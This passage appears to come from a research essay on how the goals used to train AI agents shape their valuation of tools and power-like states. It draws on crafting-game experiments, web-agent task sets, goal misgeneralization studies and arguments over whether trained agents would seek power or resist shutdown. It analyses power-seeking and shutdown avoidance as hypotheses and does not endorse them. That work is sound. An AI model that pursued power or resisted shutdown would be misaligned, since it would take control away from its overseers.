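In the small world with the tool and the armchair, an agent that practises a single goal has a contrast between the two of 1 if the goal is the tool, 0.9 if it is one of the three products, and −1 if it is the armchair. If many agents each fix on one of the five goals at random, their average contrast is (1 + 3 × 0.9 − 1) / 5 = 0.54, the same as under uniform draws. Narrow goals make individual agents' contrasts more extreme, but they raise the average value of the tool only if the agents tend to fix on goals that involve it.

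A model that picks whichever goal comes first on the list has no such tendency. A preference for easy goals could even make power-like states look less valuable. In a crafting game, it would favour goals like standing next to a tree over mining a diamond, and the iron pickaxe would then lose most of its instrumental value.

It isn't clear how far the results apply to systems such as OMNI and Voyager, whose prompts ask for something new or interesting. The potion prompt asks only which potion the model would like to create, so some of the repetition may disappear when a prompt asks for variety.

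Molinaro and colleagues used a second game, in which players fill nets with crabs, octopuses or fish and lose their progress if they switch animals. People persist with a catch longer than they should. Gemini and Qwen3 persisted about as much as people did, while GPT-5 persisted longer and Centaur gave up too early. Claude switched in only 10 of its 40 runs. Every goal in this game is to gather a resource, so the game can show how firmly players stick to a resource goal but not whether they prefer resource goals to other kinds.

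### Tasks written for web agents

Language models also write training tasks on a large scale for agents that use the web. In *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents*, Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the address of each of a million prominent websites and asked it to write one realistic task for the site or skip it. The model skipped about 85% of the sites, which left 146,746 tasks.

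Llama then gave each task a label of up to three words. The largest categories include article search, news search, recipe search and product lookup. The nearly 8,700 categories average 17 tasks each, but the 12 largest have more than 1,600 each and together make up at least 13% of the tasks. By the sorting rule, these are end-use goals.

This set lacks resource goals because the prompt ruled them out. The researchers told Llama to avoid tasks that require an account or change anything on the web, which excludes buying, selling, posting and signing up. They also gave it examples from a hand-written list of 100 tasks, most of which involve finding or retrieving something. The set therefore doesn't show what Llama would propose without the researchers' safety rules.

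Microsoft's Fara-7B, a small model that operates a web browser, learned from a more varied set of tasks. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 145,000 successful runs of tasks that language models had written. About 67% of the training tasks came from a model that explored randomly chosen websites and adjusted its task as it went. Another 28% came from sites the researchers had selected for particular activities. The table shows the main groups with reported figures.

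| Source or type of task | Attempts judged successful | Runs used in training | Share of all 145,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, ClueWeb22 list of sites | 43% | 80,800 | 56% |
| Exploration, Tranco list of sites | 16% | 20,700 | 14% |
| Shopping for one item | 9% or 35% | 6,200 | 4% |
| Restaurants | 31% | 4,400 | 3% |
| Hotels | 13% | 3,600 | 2% |
| Activities | 25% | 2,900 | 2% |
| Flights | 3% or 11% | up to 2,700 | up to 2% |
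| Shopping lists of 3–7 items | 21% | 1,700 | 1% |
| Price comparison | 33% | 1,200 | 1% |

Shopping is the closest of these to a resource goal, and the two shopping groups together make up about 5% of the runs. But the goods would belong to the user, and the researchers had the agent stop before paying for anything.

The goal distribution in training also differs from the one that the language model proposed, because only successful runs became training data:

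training share of g ∝ proposed share of g × success rate on g

On these figures, a flight task with a 3% success rate needs about 14 times as many attempts as a ClueWeb22 task to produce the same number of successful runs. If goals that involve acquiring things take many steps and often fail, filtering for successful runs will make them rarer, whatever the model's preferences.

Fara-7B's designers also filtered the proposals before any agent attempted them, keeping only tasks that were clear, useful, possible without logging in and easy to check automatically. Without these rules, up to 29% of the proposals were impossible to complete or verify. Examples include investing in cryptocurrencies and applying for a credit card, so language models sometimes propose goals that involve money or access to it. We don't know how common such proposals were among the rejected tasks, which also included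 making a phone call and reading a blog for no particular reason.

### Who decides the mix

Many designers choose the mix of tasks before a language model writes them. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a model wrote 3,000 tasks, 500 for each of six websites. The tasks include searching, posting comments, updating records and adding items to a shopping cart. This set is uniform over websites, but a shop and a forum allow different tasks, so the choice of sites largely determines which goals appear.

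*MolmoWeb* (2026) describes a method for generating tasks that copies the mix of tasks people chose. Its designers take a task from an existing benchmark and ask a language model for a similar one, sometimes on another site of the same kind. If the benchmark's writers favored shopping tasks, the new set will also include many.

Websites can also shape the goals. In *SynthAgent* (2025), a language model sorts the buttons and links on each page by function, such as searching, shopping or managing an account, and then proposes tasks that use them. A page has about six functions on average. Website owners choose the buttons to serve the site's purposes, so the tasks the agent practices reflect those purposes.

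The customer service prompt in *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) lists six kinds of airline request: bookings, changes, cancellations, refunds or compensation, seats or baggage, and loyalty programmes. Refunds and loyalty points are resources, but they go to the customer. The prompt also specifies whether the agent should fulfil or refuse the request. When the agent should refuse a refund, being able to issue one doesn't help it.

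Language models have more freedom in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), where the model tries out the available software tools, writes its own task, and adds a program that checks whether an agent has completed it. The paper acknowledges that the resulting mix of tasks may not match what people need. The tools still limit what the model can propose, just as the rules of Minecraft limited GPT-4 in Voyager.

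Robot tasks are mostly about putting objects in the right place. The prompt in *AnyTask* (2025) calls for tasks in which a robot arm picks up and places objects on a table, and its first example is putting an apple next to a banana. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a wine-pouring task tested on how much wine reaches the glass, whether any spills, and whether the robot returns the bottle to its coaster. The robot ends both tasks with nothing in its gripper, as in the Housekeep tidying tasks. These are end-use goals, but the designers chose the type of task, so they are not evidence of which goals a language model would set for a robot.

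### Access that no task asks for

These sets contain few resource or capability goals, but some kinds of access could still be valuable to an agent trained on them. For example, the Fara-7B researchers ran some of the shopping and flight tasks with BrowserBase, a commercial service that runs web browsers for software agents. The success rate for shopping was 35% with the service and 9% without it, and for flights it was 11% and 3%. The researchers don't present this as a controlled experiment, so other differences between the batches may have contributed. But if the service caused most of the gain, access to it was valuable for two quite different kinds of task, even though no task asked the agent to obtain it.

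Access plays a larger role in the next version of the system, *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Its designers built six simulated websites for email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling, where an agent can practise tasks that would require a login or have lasting effects on the real web. They also trained the new agents to complete purchases and submit forms once the user agrees, whereas Fara-7B learned to stop before such steps.

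To complete these tasks, an agent may need details of the request, the user's personal information and permission to submit. If the user says only "book me a flight", the agent has to ask for the missing details and then for approval. An agent that already has the details and permission is closer to its goal, so they have instrumental value even though getting them is never the goal itself. The details and permission would have almost no instrumental value for the look-up tasks that Llama wrote.

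This kind of access is useful for fewer goals than an iron pickaxe. Permission to submit one form doesn't help with the next. The training data also include only runs in which the agent stayed within the limits on what it could do without asking. A saved login or stored payment details would be closer to a power-like state, because they would help with many tasks on the same site.

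## From the goals to what a trained agent values

Fara-7B's designers kept only successful runs, which changed the mix of tasks before training. An agent that learns by trial and error changes its own mix in a similar way, because it learns little from goals it never reaches. Its *effective* goal distribution, the weight each goal has in what it learns, can therefore differ greatly from the one on the designers' list.

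Matthews and colleagues report how often one of their agents reached each of the 136 goals of Craftax-Classic after a billion steps of training. If the agent receives every goal equally often, we can work out which goals its successes come from.

| Kind of goal | Share of the list | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Resource goals | 40% | 30% |
| Capability goals | 4% | 4% |
| End-use goals | 56% | 66% |
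| Goals that need a wooden pickaxe | 33% | 19% |
| Goals for which a stone pickaxe matters | 15% | 1% |
| Goals for which an iron pickaxe matters | 7% | 0% |

The success rate rounds to 0.00 for 28 goals, 22 of which are resource goals (six or more lumps of coal, or any amount of iron or diamonds). The list leans towards resources partly because it includes many large or rare quantities, and the agent fails those goals.

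The stone pickaxe shows how this affects a tool's value. The agent makes one in 91% of attempts when that is its goal. A stone pickaxe also helps with 20 other goals on this list, all involving iron or diamonds, but the agent reaches none of them. The pickaxe's value to this agent is therefore nearly all direct credit, whereas for a perfect player most of it would be instrumental.

Successes are only a rough measure of the effective distribution, since an agent can also learn from failure, for example that a goal is out of reach from a given state. But if a goal seems equally out of reach with and without a tool, practising it gives the agent no reason to value the tool.

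### Which goals the agent practises

In the full Craftax list, 108 goals, about a fifth of the total, ask for ten or more of a single item. The agent held 10–14 pieces of wood in 90% of attempts and 15–19 pieces in 7%. Its success rate was 0.00 for every larger amount of wood and for ten or more lumps of coal, lumps of iron or torches.

The main experiments drew only goals that the agent had already satisfied at least once, so a goal such as holding 95–99 lumps of coal could stay on the list without the agent ever practising it. Even with this rule, the agent failed to reach its goal in most attempts.

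How much an agent learns from those failures depends on the training method. With two standard methods that Matthews and colleagues tested, the agent learns only about the goal it was pursuing, so it learns very little from a failed attempt. Their own all-goals method, Learning Everything all at Once (LEO), lets an agent that fails to find a diamond but passes some coal still learn about reaching coal.

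Removing the rule made little difference in Craftax-Classic. In the full game, removing it hurt every method, but LEO's lead over the standard methods grew because LEO could still learn a considerable amount while pursuing an impossible goal. The same uniform list can therefore produce different effective distributions, since hundreds of unreachable goals take much more practice away from the others with a standard method than with LEO.

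The length of the list also matters. In experiments with random subsets of the goals, the average success rate of PPO, a standard method, fell steadily as the subsets grew, while LEO's performance levelled off at about 150 goals.

The exception was the stone pickaxe, which PPO got better at making. That goal was in every subset, so the agent received it less often in larger subsets, and more practice on it can't explain the improvement. So a tool can become more valuable in practice even when its share of the goal distribution falls, as long as the added goals teach the agent how to get it.

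### Which goals the agent learns about afterwards

Hindsight experience replay worked best for Matthews and colleagues when it added two copies of each stretch of play, one labelled with a random goal and the other with a goal that the agent satisfied at the end of the stretch.

An agent in Craftax usually satisfies several goals at once. Suppose it has some wood, some stone and a wooden pickaxe, and stands with grass on three sides and a tree on the fourth. It then satisfies two resource goals, one capability goal and four position goals. If the program picks one of these seven at random, it has a 14% chance of picking a capability goal, compared with 4% if it draws from the whole list. An agent in the same place with nothing in its pack would satisfy only the four position goals.

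Relabelling therefore makes the agent practise goals of having things more often as it acquires more of them. An agent that makes a pickaxe early satisfies the goal of having one for the rest of the episode, but it satisfies the goal of standing next to a tree only while it stays there. This gives the pickaxe goal more weight in training, but it doesn't make the pickaxe more useful for other goals.

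LEO avoids this shift because its updates always cover the whole list.

### What the network shares between goals

A standard goal-conditioned network receives both the state and the goal. LEO's network receives only the state and produces a separate estimate for every combination of action and goal. To pursue a goal, the agent uses only the estimates for that goal. This lets LEO learn about all the goals while running only 34% slower than a method that learns about one goal at a time. Relabelling every step with all 512 goals in the usual way is 264 times slower than LEO.

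LEO's disadvantage is that its network has to handle every goal at once. It made progress on many hard goals but often did worse than the standard methods on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues therefore trained a LEO network and a standard one on the same experience, and called the combination Dual LEO. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two networks' estimates, with 30% of the weight on LEO's.

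The LEO part learned early to reach the goal of holding one lump of coal, but it didn't do so reliably. Its successes gave the standard network examples to learn from, and that network then became good at the task. The standard network never learned the task when it was trained on its own with the same underlying method. The value an agent gives to a state can therefore depend on how its network learns, as well as on its goals and its environment.

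The design could also affect whether a rough rule such as "tools are good" spreads from one goal to another. In a standard network, all goals share the same weights, so learning that a pickaxe helps with getting diamonds could also raise the estimate of how much it helps with standing next to grass. LEO shares most of its network across goals but has separate weights for each goal in the last layer, which should make it easier to keep the two estimates separate.

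Even in a standard network, an unwarranted preference for tools is unlikely to last for goals the agent practises often. The agent reaches grass in nearly every attempt, for example, so training would soon correct an estimate for that goal that depended on having a pickaxe. The preference is more likely to last for goals the agent rarely practises. This is a guess based on how the networks work, and the published success rates can't confirm it.

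### When the agent doesn't know its goal

Du and colleagues trained some ELLM agents without showing them the language model's suggestions. These agents had to learn a single value for each situation, averaged over everything the model might suggest there.

This average is lower than the average value for an agent that knows its goal. In the small world with the tool and the armchair, an agent that has the tool (T) can make one of three products. It always makes the right one if it knows which to make, but if it has to guess and the products are equally likely, it is right a third of the time. Not knowing the goal therefore cuts the tool's instrumental credit to a third but leaves its direct credit unchanged.

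| Goal distribution | Contrast with the armchair if the agent knows its goal | Contrast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Tool-heavy | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| End products only | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Leisure | −0.43 | −0.61 |

The tool-heavy and end-product distributions give almost the same contrast for an agent that knows its goal. If the agent doesn't know its goal, the contrast is nearly twice as large when the designer asks for the tool itself. Explicit capability goals matter more in this case because a tool that keeps many options open is worth less to an agent that doesn't know which option to take.

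ELLM's agents have two advantages over the agent in this example. They can satisfy several suggestions one after another, so a wrong guess doesn't end the episode. In the main experiments, they also see the scene description on which the language model bases its suggestions. An agent that sees a cow can learn that the model will probably suggest attacking it. This may be why Du and colleagues found no significant advantage from showing agents the suggestions.

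ELLM doesn't reward a goal twice in the same episode, but an uninformed agent can't directly see which goals it has already achieved. Its pack offers a clue. An agent carrying wood has already chopped a tree, so it can't earn that reward again. A fuller pack could therefore lower the network's estimate, as it did for the agent that Naderi and colleagues studied, even when the items are useful.

### Pursuing means that have become useless

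An agent might learn to pursue a tool for its own sake even if it was never rewarded for having one. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward, but picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having.

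The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half the keys were useless and collecting them delayed its rewards.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports a similar result in a game where an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. In longer episodes, an agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced the monsters running out and shields having no further use, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

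A habit of this kind can last if situations that would expose it are rare in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. If pursuing the wrong goal leads to a bad result in at most a fraction ε of training situations, some agent that always pursues the wrong goal scores well enough for training to stop. For example, if training stops within 0.02 of the best score, the agent could gather tools everywhere even if this is a mistake in 1% of situations. The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training is likely to produce it.

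We can apply the same reasoning to goal distributions if we treat the goal as part of the situation. An iron pickaxe doesn't help with 93% of the goals on the Craftax-Classic list. An agent that spent two hundred steps making one before every task would lose most of its reward on nearby goals, so training on this list would strongly discourage the habit. If people set only goals that require a pickaxe, training would never discourage it. Leaving out the goals for which tools are a waste of time can therefore be enough to make an agent too interested in tools.

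Only a few such goals may be needed to prevent the problem. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent trained on a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods made agents more likely to pursue the intended goal, but sometimes failed.

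None of these agents was trained to pursue many different goals on command. The experiments show that trained agents can pursue a means after it has become useless, but they don't show whether training on a broad set of goals makes this more or less likely.

### A language model and a useless key

A newer experiment found a milder version of this behaviour in a language model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, on reaching a goal square in a grid. The model moved one step at a time and could see the whole map.

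In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key to open it. The model succeeded in all 100 attempts. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Most of the model's moves were correct, but 75% of the wrong ones took it closer to the key. Some wrong moves would go toward the key by chance, so the 75% probably overstates how much the key influenced the model.

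In another test, the model could take either of two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without the key. The model may have preferred one of the routes regardless of the key, but its paths with and without the key differed considerably.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions didn't fully override this. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were, which could have implied that the key mattered. In either case, the model's tendency to pursue keys didn't require training in these grids.

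People have the same association. Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which human players relied on knowing that keys open doors, and explored much less effectively when a game's objects no longer carried such meanings. People write about keys mostly when keys are useful, so a model trained on their writing may learn to expect a key to be worth having. Human goals could therefore influence an agent before designers choose any practice goals.

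### Would agents trained on ordinary goals seek power?

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that incentives to seek power are likely to persist after training. Many reward functions fit an agent's behaviour in training equally well. In the coin game, for example, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" both fit. Krakovna and Kramar call the set of these reward functions the *training-compatible goal set* and assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of them.

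They then imagine a new situation in which the agent can either let itself be shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so training doesn't determine how much reward the learned goal gives them. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping its reward for being shut down with its reward for some state the agent could return to again and again produces a new goal that fits the training data just as well. But a patient agent with the new goal would rather carry on, because it can collect the larger reward many times. If there are nine such states, at least nine goals favour carrying on for every one that favours shutdown.

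This argument brings back the uniform distribution that training on human goals seemed to replace. It assumes that training determines the agent's goal only in familiar situations, and that in new ones every way of assigning the rewards is equally likely. The proof therefore holds whether people asked for tools, products or armchairs. If it describes real agents, the choice of training goals has little effect on how they behave in completely unfamiliar situations.

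Turner, who developed the original theorems about POWER, has since objected that networks don't choose at random among the goals that fit their training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. Most reward functions that fit the training data would have sent it somewhere else, since they could assign any reward to the new mazes. The agent kept doing something closely related to what had earned it rewards in training.

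Krakovna and Kramar could best reply that their conclusion may hold even if this assumption is false. An agent that wants to reach the upper right corner can't get there after being shut down, and shutdown would also prevent it from achieving most other goals it might learn. But this reply relies on the general argument that staying active is useful, and the proof adds little to that argument. Turner still expects agents with goals to show such tendencies, but doesn't think this proof supports that expectation.

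Turner objects more broadly that a reward function is not a goal. On this view, reward changes the network during training by strengthening whatever led to the reward. An agent rewarded for putting away rubbish may learn to pick up rubbish when it sees some, without wanting reward or trying to maximise anything. If so, averaging optimal values over reward functions measures how useful a state is, but doesn't predict what a trained agent will want. Langosco and colleagues also found that the part of their agent that chose actions and the part that estimated values had learned different substitutes for the intended goal. A network can therefore assign too high a value to a state that the agent makes no special effort to reach.

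But the goal distribution still matters if Turner is right. Suppose an agent in the small world practises making only the three products, each equally often. It picks up the tool in every successful attempt and makes any particular product in a third of them. Training therefore strengthens the habit of picking up the tool three times as often as it strengthens the habit of making any one product. With the leisure distribution, the agent would need the tool in only 30% of attempts. Turner's account gives a reason to expect an agent to come to value steps that many tasks share. However, because the network is given the goal, it may learn to pick up the tool only when the task requires it.

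Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about power often combine: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The average value of a state over many goals is evidence only for the first claim. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

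He makes a similar objection to arguments that count rearranged goals. The values of a person who would help an old lady across the street could in theory be rearranged to rank robbing her highest, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have turned out that way. The values an agent acquires depend on how it learns and what it learns from, and counting possible goals accounts for neither.

A good reply to the bank example is that people learn their scruples from long experience of how their actions affect others, while a goal-conditioned agent gets comparable lessons only if its designers include them. In the crafting games, taking more wood or iron than necessary usually only takes extra time, so an agent trained there has no reason to learn restraint. Such an agent is therefore more likely than a person to pursue what is useful. It won't necessarily do so, because an agent that knows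 its goal can still learn to leave a tool alone when the task doesn't call for it.

Thorstad also expects mistakes like the one with the keys and chests to become rarer as systems become more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it explained why this would be a bad strategy. The results of Arghal and colleagues are a reason for caution here, because a model may be able to explain that a key is useless and still walk towards it. But GPT-OSS-20B is much weaker than the best current models, and it reached its goal in 98.9% of attempts in the grids where the key had no door. The key rarely kept it from the goal, so the experiment gives some support to Thorstad's second claim and almost none to the third.
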